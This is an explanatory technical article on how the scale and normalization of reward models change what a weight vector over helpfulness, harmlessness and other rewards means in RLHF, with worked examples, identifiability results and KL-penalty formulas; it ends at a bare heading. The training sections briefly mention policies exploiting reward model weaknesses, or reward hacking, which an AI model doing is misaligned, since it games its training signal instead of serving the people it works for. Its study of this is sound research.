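# How reward model scale and normalization determine what a weight vector means

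## What does a weight vector over reward models do?

A weight vector over reward models is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each model and usually summing to one, used to compute a weighted sum of the models' scores. Each reward model gives a numerical score to a large language model's response to a prompt, based on some quality such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. Developers use the weighted sum to train a model or to choose among responses it has already written, and they usually use the weights to record how much each quality should count. If the weights are 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, how far they can be read as a statement of priorities depends on the scores they multiply.

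### Reward models, and why there are several

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A developer then takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their scores.

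Training a single reward model on comparisons about every quality is a problem because the qualities can conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Each model systematically favoured the response that annotators judging the other quality had rejected. *Llama 2* (2023) optimized one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because of the same tension.

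Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested the alternative of training a single reward model on mixed data. They trained 54 small reward models, a third on helpfulness comparisons, a third on harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. They then measured how often the mixed model was right on test items that at least one of the two specialists got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is strict, because when the specialists disagree on a two-way comparison, one of them must be right. But some of the gaps are too large for that to explain. On one adversarial set of instruction-following items, the harmlessness specialists averaged 74% accuracy and the mixed models averaged 21%.

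Keeping the reward models separate also has practical advantages. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, point out that people find it easier to compare two essays on novelty or clarity than overall. A developer can also reuse separate reward models with many different weightings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, do this to produce a range of language models for people with different priorities.

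### Adding the scores

With several scores per response, a system needs some rule for ranking responses. The weighted sum is the simplest:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the score on reward dimension i (one of the separately scored qualities) and wᵢ is its weight. Xiong and Singh say that nearly all earlier work combines rewards this way.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another, and the weights determine how large the high score must be. This is sometimes unwelcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the weighted sum's main problem, because helpfulness can outweigh safety, and offers a safer rule that maximizes helpfulness only while safety stays above a threshold. The rule in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is also stricter than addition. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a safety score of zero makes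 the whole reward zero, however helpful the response. A weighted sum would still give that response credit for helpfulness.

Suppose a language model has written three responses to one prompt. A is a complete answer with no warning, B is a slightly less complete answer with a warning, and C is close to a refusal. Two reward models score the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

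| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | Total at (0.75, 0.25) | Total at (0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | **2.5** | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | **2.5** |

Equal weights select B. Three-to-one weights in favour of helpfulness select A, and the reverse selects C.

The choice depends on the trade-off rate, which is how many points on one reward dimension offset the loss of one point on another. Losing one point on dimension 1 lowers the total by w₁, and each point gained on dimension 2 raises it by w₂, so it takes w₁/w₂ points on dimension 2 to offset the loss. Moving from A to B loses one point of helpfulness and gains two of harmlessness, which raises the total when w₁/w₂ is below 2. Moving from B to C loses two points of helpfulness and gains one of harmlessness, which raises the total only when w₁/w₂ is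 below 0.5. B therefore has the highest total when w₁/w₂ is between 0.5 and 2, or equivalently when the helpfulness weight is between one third and two thirds.

So in this example, moving the helpfulness weight from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't change which response is selected, but moving it from 0.65 to 0.7 does. Only the ratio of the weights matters for the selection, and changing it selects a different response only when the ratio crosses a break-even point that the scores determine.

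### The Pareto front

All three responses in the example lie on the Pareto front, the set of achievable outcomes where improving one reward dimension means worsening another. A response with scores (2, 1) would be off the front, because B scores higher on both dimensions.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the standard argument for why weighted sums suit this setting. An outcome that maximizes a sum with strictly positive weights must be on the Pareto front, because any outcome that was better on one dimension and no worse on the rest would have a higher total. This guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, because it may then be possible to improve the unweighted dimension without making any other worse.

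However, some responses on the front are not selected by any weights. Suppose a fourth response has scores (2, 2.25). It is on the front because no other response beats it on both dimensions, but it beats B only if w₁/w₂ is below 0.25 and beats C only if w₁/w₂ is above 0.75, so no weights select it. A system that can randomize loses little, because tossing a coin between B and C gives better average scores of (2, 2.5). But if the system must pick one response, changing the weights will never make it pick the fourth.

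### Training with a weighted sum

The simpler use of the totals is to choose among finished responses. A developer can also train the language model so that responses with high totals become more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy π, which assigns a probability to each response y given a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref.

Maximizing the total without restraint is risky. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost with strength β for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the reference policy. For a weighted sum of rewards, Zhou and colleagues write the objective, in slightly different notation, as

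maximize E[ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π produces, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Apart from this normalization, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(weighted total / β).

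*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For a fixed prompt x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. The formula is older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and observes that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. In Dymetman's general version, a vector of parameters multiplies a vector of features. If the features are reward scores, the parameters are wᵢ/β, so a weight affects the trained policy only through its ratio to the penalty strength β.

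Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With equal weights and β = 1, the best policy produces B 45% of the time and A and C 27% each. With β = 0.1, it produces B almost 99% of the time. The earlier break-even points still apply. For example, training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((2w₂ − w₁)/β), which is 1 when w₁/w₂ = 2.

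With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the optimal policy may not be on the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness. At β = 1, its average scores are about (2.73, 1.73), while a policy that always answered with B would score (3, 2), which is better on both dimensions. The optimum is on the front only if closeness to the reference policy counts as a third objective.

A second caution is that the formula describes the optimum, which real training may miss. A larger weight makes a quality count for more in the objective but does not guarantee more of it after training. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several reward functions for language models that generate process models, which are structured descriptions of how a process runs. One reward function put 60% of its weight on syntactic quality, yet the syntax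 score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward function without that emphasis, because the language model had settled into a narrow range of mostly rule-breaking outputs. The alternative also did better on every other quality, so training had apparently missed a policy that would have scored higher even under the syntax-heavy reward function.

### Where the weights come from

Often a developer simply picks the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives safety twice the weight of other qualities, on the grounds that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. Other developers use trial and error. For *SAVeR²* (2026), a safety training method for reasoning models, they tried several ratios for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, found training unstable when one dominated, and kept 1:1:1. A user can also set the weights, through a slider or in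 words. Lee and colleagues train a single model that takes the weights from a prompt such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model gives a list when helpfulness has full weight, adds advice about local laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses when harmlessness has full weight. A system can also infer the weights from a user's choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards and estimates the weights from pairwise choices. Such evidence is usually scarce. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note that users in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, have only 5.7 conversations on average.

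Wherever the weights come from, researchers tend to describe them as importances. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), each weight "indicates the relative importance" of its objective, and Kim, Moondra and colleagues use nearly the same words in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026). But they also warn that if a user considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, a policy with weights (0.75, 0.25) may not behave as the user intended.

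The three responses show how this could happen. Weights of (0.75, 0.25) select A, which has the lowest harmlessness score of the three. Perhaps the user wanted that. But with these weights, the user accepts losing up to three points of harmlessness to gain one point of helpfulness, and a user who thinks of helpfulness as three times as important has probably never considered a trade in points.

Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 trade one point of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, but the size of a point on each scale is arbitrary. If the same harmlessness judgements were scored in points of a different size, the same weights could select a different response. The weights also don't show how much more helpful a response must be to rise from 3 to 4, or how much harm separates a 2 from a 0.

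## Why is the scale of a reward model arbitrary?

The comparisons used to train a reward model contain no scores. Many sets of scores fit the same comparisons equally well, so the meaning of a one-point difference depends on which set the developer ends up with.

### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b, given prompt x, is

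P(a over b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Scores of 4 and 3 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 104 and 103. A developer can add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt, because it appears in both scores and cancels. (It may stop cancelling if a system transforms the scores before adding them, for instance with a log-sigmoid.)

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general rule. If comparisons link a set of responses, directly or through other responses, any scores that reproduce the choice probabilities are unique except for one constant added to all of them. Annotators normally compare responses only to the same prompt, so nothing links the responses to different prompts, and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A trained network still outputs a definite number for every response, but the comparisons don't determine these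 constants, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 1 on another.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways to handle the arbitrary scale. A developer can impose a normalization constraint, or use only the comparisons and rankings that the reward model produces. A plain weighted sum does neither, because it uses the raw numbers.

### A shift or an affine change?

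Multiplying the scores by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the predicted preference. Tripling the scores from 4 and 3 to 12 and 9 raises it from 73% to 95%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore write that Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable up to an additive constant. In the settings of some other papers, the scale is undetermined too. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, learn from rankings of preferences by strength, and say that these identify scores only up to a linear transformation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies noiseless preferences between stretches of an agent's behaviour and proves that the reward is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning a rescaling combined with a shift.

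The apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about noise. The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple picture of choice, in which each response has a utility equal to its score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. If the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, their difference has a logistic distribution with scale 1, which gives the formula above. With logistic noise of scale s, it becomes

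P(a over b) = σ( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / s )

A reward gap of 1 with noise parameter s = 1 and a gap of 10 with s = 10 both give a 73% probability of preferring the higher-reward response. Setting s = 1 is a convention, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists it among the assumptions that reduce a more general model to Bradley-Terry. If s is free, comparisons can't distinguish a wide gap with a lot of noise from a narrow gap with little, however many are collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves out the noise parameter, which it calls the temperature, because scaling the reward has the same effect. A user's weights and choice temperature have the same ambiguity, which *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes by requiring the weights to sum to one.

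So the scores are determined up to a shift if the noise level is fixed, and only up to an affine change otherwise. Fixing the noise level gives the scores a definite unit, but that unit can still differ between reward models.

### Invariance results in reward learning

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work this out for many kinds of data. For each kind, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same, even with infinitely many samples. In their setting an agent moves through a series of states and collects reward at each step, and annotators compare trajectories by total reward. Scoring a whole response to a prompt is the one-step case. For complete trajectories, their results on comparisons come to this:

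| Data | Changes to total reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices, with logistic noise of known size | Adding a constant |
| Noiseless choices | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, possibly others |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over trajectories | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |

The constant is the same for every starting state because these annotators can compare trajectories that start in different states. When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result for learning from an expert's behaviour, which identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state.

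If an annotator errs more often on close pairs, their choices reveal how close two options are as well as which is better. Noiseless choices reveal only which is better. Knox and colleagues give an example of what is lost without noise. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by half a point on average. If the win were worth 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better. But noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes are the same in both cases, since winning beats safety and safety beats losing.

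Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. This is a serious limitation because nobody knows the form of a real annotator's noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour.

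The arbitrary scale doesn't matter when a developer uses a single reward model to pick the highest-scoring response, because multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the order of responses unchanged. It can matter in a weighted sum of reward models. If one model's scores can be multiplied by any positive constant c₁ and another's by a separate constant c₂, the ranking of responses by total can depend on c₁/c₂.

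### Annotator agreement as the unit

With the noise scale set to 1, the score gap that fits a pair of responses is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the higher-scoring response.

| Share of annotators who agree | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 60% | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| 75% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| 90% | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| 99% | ln 99 = 4.60 |

The gap between two responses' rewards in a Bradley-Terry model therefore reflects how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. Suppose annotators agree 90% of the time about which response is briefer, because brevity is easy to see, and 60% of the time about which is less harmful, because the harm is subtle. The gap on the brevity model is then 5.4 times the gap on the harmlessness model. This ratio doesn't measure how much a user cares about each quality, since the two reward models would be the same for a user who worries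 a lot about harm and hardly at all about length.

Annotators can disagree on a comparison because the two responses are close in value, or because they differ greatly in a way that is hard to notice. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is any bias unrelated to value. Even if we know η, we can infer only the product βΔ from the choices. If β is the same for every comparison and there is no bias, the fitted reward model is the true one multiplied by β.

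Xing analysed an experiment with known true differences to see how much β can vary. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per step of true difference for one participant and by 2.70 for another. Ignoring any bias, the first would be right 61% of the time on a one-step difference and the second 94%. Reward models fitted to these two people's choices would differ sixfold in scale even though the bars were the same. This was a perceptual task, so the factor of six may not carry over to judgements of text.

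The unit can also vary within one reward model. In another of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B by the same amount that B is better than C. Because annotators' attention differs between the pairs, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score.

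Real votes on language models show a milder version. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So the votes don't fit a single scale exactly, but the misfit is small and could come from pooling votes over different prompts and voters.

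Annotator agreement can still provide some evidence of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues use it alongside response times, reasoning that faster answers often go with stronger preferences. Because they treat both signals as noisy and confounded, they compare them only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations with response times, their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. This suggests that such signals carry some information about the size of a difference within a group. They don't show how to convert between the scales of two qualities that different annotators judged under different instructions.

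### Training choices and hand-written ranges

Agreement sets the unit only if training reaches the gaps in the table, and often it can't. If the only label on a pair says that a is better, the training loss is −ln σ(gap), which is 0.105 at a gap of 2.2 and 0.012 at a gap of 4.4. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. For pairs like this, the final size of the scores depends on how long the developer trains and how strongly regularization penalizes large parameters.

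The scale also depends on how a developer records disagreement between annotators. If six of ten annotators prefer response A to response B, a soft label of 0.6 makes the best reward gap between them 0.41. A majority vote turns the label into 1, so the best gap has no upper limit. Fang and colleagues trained reward models both ways and found smaller gaps with soft labels.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the difference, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves accuracy unchanged. In one comparison, a small reward model trained on soft labels was right on 57.5% of the pairs in the PPE-P benchmark, and one trained on majority labels was right on 58.5%. Their cross-entropies, which penalize confident mistakes, were 0.76 and 1.23, while always predicting 50% would give 0.69. We would expect this if majority labels had stretched the scores well beyond what the model's accuracy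 justified.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds another setting that affects scale. DPO trains a language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that the trained policy π implies:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here β is again the penalty strength. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. *A-IPO* (2025), which adapts this approach to infer what users intend, uses that term as the free baseline. The comparisons determine β times the difference in log-ratios. At 90% agreement that product should be 2.20, so the log-ratios differ by 22 if β is 0.1 and by 4.4 if β is 0.5. If a developer uses raw log-ratios as scores, the scale of those scores therefore depends on β. Multiplying by the β used in training corrects this, provided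 that training got close to its optimum.

Other scores don't come from comparisons. A developer may write one rubric that runs from 0 to 1 and another that runs from −3 to 3, so that moving from worst to best adds one point on the first and six on the second. Even a shared range doesn't ensure that points are comparable. Fang and colleagues asked a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and gave clarity and safety a weight of 0.10 each. Nothing in the rating instructions makes one point of clarity comparable to one point of safety.

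### Fixing the unit with anchors

Comparisons don't fix the level or unit of the scores, so someone has to choose both. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the common practice of subtracting the mean score as choosing a shift, and that of dividing by the standard deviation as changing the effective temperature. The paper calls the search for principled criteria an open problem.

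A different approach is to collect labels on single responses. Fang and colleagues do this for a Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean utility r and a standard deviation s, so that it can express disagreement separately from quality. The probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. This is the ambiguity between scale and noise again, now inside a model that tries to learn both.

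Their solution is to set two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and label whether each response's utility exceeds each one. If a response exceeds threshold k with probability qₖ, let zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ). Then zₖ = (r − τₖ)/s, which gives two equations in two unknowns:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 97.7% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. A response that passes them 84% and 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. The two responses have the same average quality, but people disagree more about the second.

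In practice, Fang and colleagues did not collect these labels from people. They scored the responses with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained on comparisons and anchor labels together. These are the accuracies of their smallest models (1 billion parameters) on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with the range over the three anchor sources in the last column:

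| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The gain is large on MultiPref and modest or absent elsewhere. On PPE-P, the anchored versions of these models never beat Bradley-Terry by more than 1.3 points. The anchors did help in reinforcement learning. Scores from a stronger reward model soon fell for the policy trained with the unanchored Gaussian model but stayed stable for the policies trained with the anchored versions.

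It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale. The anchor labels also carry information from other models, and Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning from a stronger model. The simulations give clearer evidence because their anchor labels came from the same known utilities as the comparisons. In those simulations, the anchored model recovered both means and standard deviations better than the unanchored one.

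*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another kind of anchor, known margins. Suppose the comparison score for a pair is the reward gap minus a known margin c, all divided by an unknown scale q. For three responses i, j and k to one prompt, adding the scores for (i, j) and (j, k) and subtracting the score for (i, k) cancels the rewards and leaves −(c_ij + c_jk − c_ik)/q. Because the margins are known, this determines q unless c_ij + c_jk = c_ik, which makes the expression zero. However, someone has to supply the margins in raw units first.

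Thresholds have the same limitation. In the worked example, moving them from −1 and 1 to −10 and 10 while keeping the same pass rates would make every r and s ten times larger. With percentile thresholds, the unit is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of one source's scores on one dataset, so a different source or dataset would give a different unit.

A developer could instead use thresholds with a fixed meaning, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", for every reward model, which would make the scores easier to compare. But the developer would still have to decide whether going from acceptable to excellent in helpfulness is worth as much as the same step in harmlessness, which no annotator has judged.

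## What happens to the selected trade-off when a reward is rescaled?

Multiplying every score of a reward model by a positive number has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying that model's weight by the same number. If a developer triples the helpfulness scores and leaves both weights at 0.5, the system selects the same response it would have selected from the original scores with weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for the other reward.

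### Effective weights

Suppose each reward rᵢ becomes aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The total is then

Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ) = Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢ)rᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response has the highest total, though a shift can matter under non-linear rules. The other term is a weighted sum of the original scores in which reward i has an effective weight of aᵢwᵢ instead of wᵢ. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a system that generates several candidate continuations as a language model writes and chooses among them by reward score.

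Effective weights usually don't sum to one, but the selected trade-off depends only on their ratios, as Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*. We can therefore divide the effective weights by their sum, S = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, to compare them with weights that do sum to one. For example, if two rewards each have a weight of 0.5, tripling the helpfulness reward gives effective weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum of 2 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

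In the running example, the three responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (4, 0) for A, (3, 2) for B and (1, 3) for C. These are their totals at equal weights:

| Response | Original scores | Helpfulness tripled | Harmlessness tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | **6** | 2 |
| B | **2.5** | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | **5** |

Tripling the helpfulness reward moves the choice from B to A, and tripling the harmlessness reward moves it from B to C. Neither change affects the responses or how each reward model ranks them. Equal weights still trade one point of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, but when helpfulness is tripled, moving from B to A gains three points of helpfulness instead of one, which is more than the two points of harmlessness it loses.

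A smaller factor might not have changed the selected response, because B has the highest total as long as the ratio of effective weights, a₁w₁/(a₂w₂), is between 0.5 and 2. At equal weights, multiplying helpfulness by 1.9 still selects B, but multiplying it by 2.1 selects A. Other prompts have different break-even points, so a modest rescaling will typically change the selected response on some prompts but not others. A developer who checks only a few prompts could easily miss the change.

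With three or more rewards, rescaling one changes its trade-off rate against each of the others but not the rates among the others. If three rewards have equal weights and a developer triples the first reward, the effective weights, normalized to sum to 1, are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weights on the second and third rewards have each fallen from 1/3 to 1/5, but one point on the second still offsets one point on the third.

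The derivation also assumes that aᵢ is the same for every prompt. If a reward model's scores are multiplied by 3 on medical questions but unchanged on coding questions, the same stated weight vector produces different effective weights for the two kinds of question, and no single correction fixes both.

The same problem arises without explicit rescaling when rewards differ in spread, meaning the standard deviation of their scores over some set of responses. Any reward can be written as its mean plus its spread times a standardized score, so the spread acts as aᵢ. Suppose one reward has a weight of 0.1 and a spread of 20, and another has a weight of 0.9 and a spread of 1. Their effective weights on the standardized scores are 2 and 0.9, so the first reward has 10% of the stated weight but 69% of the effective weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement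 learning, warns that a term with a large variance can dominate a sum even if its weight is small. Karmakar and colleagues found that, at equal weights, differences in spread left one of their three rewards with less than a tenth of the total influence.

### Correcting the weights

If a developer knows the factors, the correction is simple. The new weights vᵢ must make each product aᵢvᵢ proportional to the old weight wᵢ, so

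vᵢ = (wᵢ/aᵢ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ/aⱼ)

When helpfulness is tripled and the old weights are both 0.5, the ratios wᵢ/aᵢ are 1/6 and 1/2. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The totals are now 3 for A, 3.75 for B and 3 for C. These are 1.5 times the original totals, so B again has the highest total.

Engineers have long used a formula of this kind. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) combines two costs of a road and divides the user's weight on each cost by the range of that cost along the Pareto front. The stated purpose is to get a solution consistent with the user's weights. This is the correction above with the range in place of aᵢ. When a developer has tripled a reward, the correction exactly restores the earlier selection. The road planners have no earlier selection to restore, so dividing by the range instead decides what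 a weight will mean. It makes the full range of one cost count as much as the full range of the other when the weights are equal, and a user might not agree that the two ranges matter equally.

### Rescaling under a KL penalty

So far S has not mattered, but it does when a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty of strength β. Putting the rescaled rewards into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

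π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σᵢ aᵢwᵢrᵢ(x, y) / β )

The bᵢ have cancelled, since they multiply the probability of every response by the same number. The exponent can be rewritten as

Σᵢ aᵢwᵢrᵢ / β = Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢ/S) rᵢ / (β/S)

Multiplying each reward by a factor aᵢ has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the original rewards, changing each weight from wᵢ to aᵢwᵢ/S, and changing the penalty strength from β to β/S, where S is the sum of the aᵢwᵢ. Rescaling therefore changes both the mix of qualities the policy is optimized for and how strongly it is optimized for them. With factors of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 each, the equivalent weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the equivalent penalty strength is half the original.

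The table below shows the best policy for several rescalings of the running example. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the stated β is 1, and the stated weights are equal except in the last row.

| Change | Equivalent weights | Equivalent β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Helpfulness tripled | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
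| Harmlessness divided by 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.5 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Both tripled | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| Helpfulness tripled, weights corrected to (0.25, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67 | 24% | 51% | 24% |

Tripling helpfulness raises the probability of A from 27% to 60%. Most of the increase comes from the change in mix, since weights of (0.75, 0.25) with β still at 1 would raise it to 50%. The weaker penalty adds the other ten points. Dividing harmlessness by 3 would have the same effect as tripling helpfulness if the system just picked the highest total. Here the two changes lead to different policies, because tripling helpfulness weakens the penalty while dividing harmlessness by 3 strengthens it.

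The corrected weights in the last row restore the mix but don't fully undo the rescaling, because making them sum to one multiplied every total by 1.5. B's probability is therefore 51% instead of 45%. A developer can get the original policy back by also raising β to 1.5, or in general to β/Σⱼ(wⱼ/aⱼ). Alternatively, the developer can leave β at 1 and use the weights from before that last step, 1/6 and 1/2, which don't sum to one.

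### A common factor for all rewards

If a developer multiplies every reward by the same number c, then S = c, the equivalent weights are the original weights, and the equivalent penalty is β/c. The trade-off rates don't change, but the gaps between totals are c times as wide, so when c > 1 the policy moves further from the reference policy in the same direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy can produce. A very large c has the same effect, so in the limit the policy picks the highest total among those responses.

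Some developers limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that multiplying all the rewards by a common factor then has no effect, as long as the limit constrains the policy. In the running example, the original policy has a KL divergence of 0.03 from the reference policy. Tripling both rewards with β fixed at 1 raises it to 0.27. With a limit of 0.03, the developer would have to triple β as well, which restores the original policy.

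However, a limit on the divergence doesn't preserve the mix. If only helpfulness is tripled and the divergence has to stay at 0.03, the best policy gives A about 41%, B 37% and C 22%, so A still overtakes B.

Two training procedures with the same optimum can still produce different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two such procedures. The first trains for k rounds, using the result of each round as the reference policy for the next. The second trains for one round with β/k, which is equivalent to making rewards k times as large. The formula predicts the same policy for both if every round reaches its optimum. In the experiments, the two procedures achieved matching scores from the reward model, but the repeated rounds achieved a significantly higher true reward, which the paper attributes to the dynamics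 of optimization. So we should use β/S as a guide to the policy that training aims for, and still check the trained model.

The strength of optimization also affects how much a user loses from an uncorrected rescaling. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a user who wants different weights from those a developer trained the policy for. It shows that if the two sets of weights favour different responses, the user is bound to lose something once the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the user in the running example wanted equal weights on the original scores, and someone tripled helpfulness without telling them. At β = 1, the average total by the user's standard falls only from 2.23 to 2.18, because both policies still spread their probability over several responses. At β = 0.1, it falls from 2.49 to 2.00, because the policy trained on the tripled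 score answers with A almost every time.

### Which responses the weights can still reach

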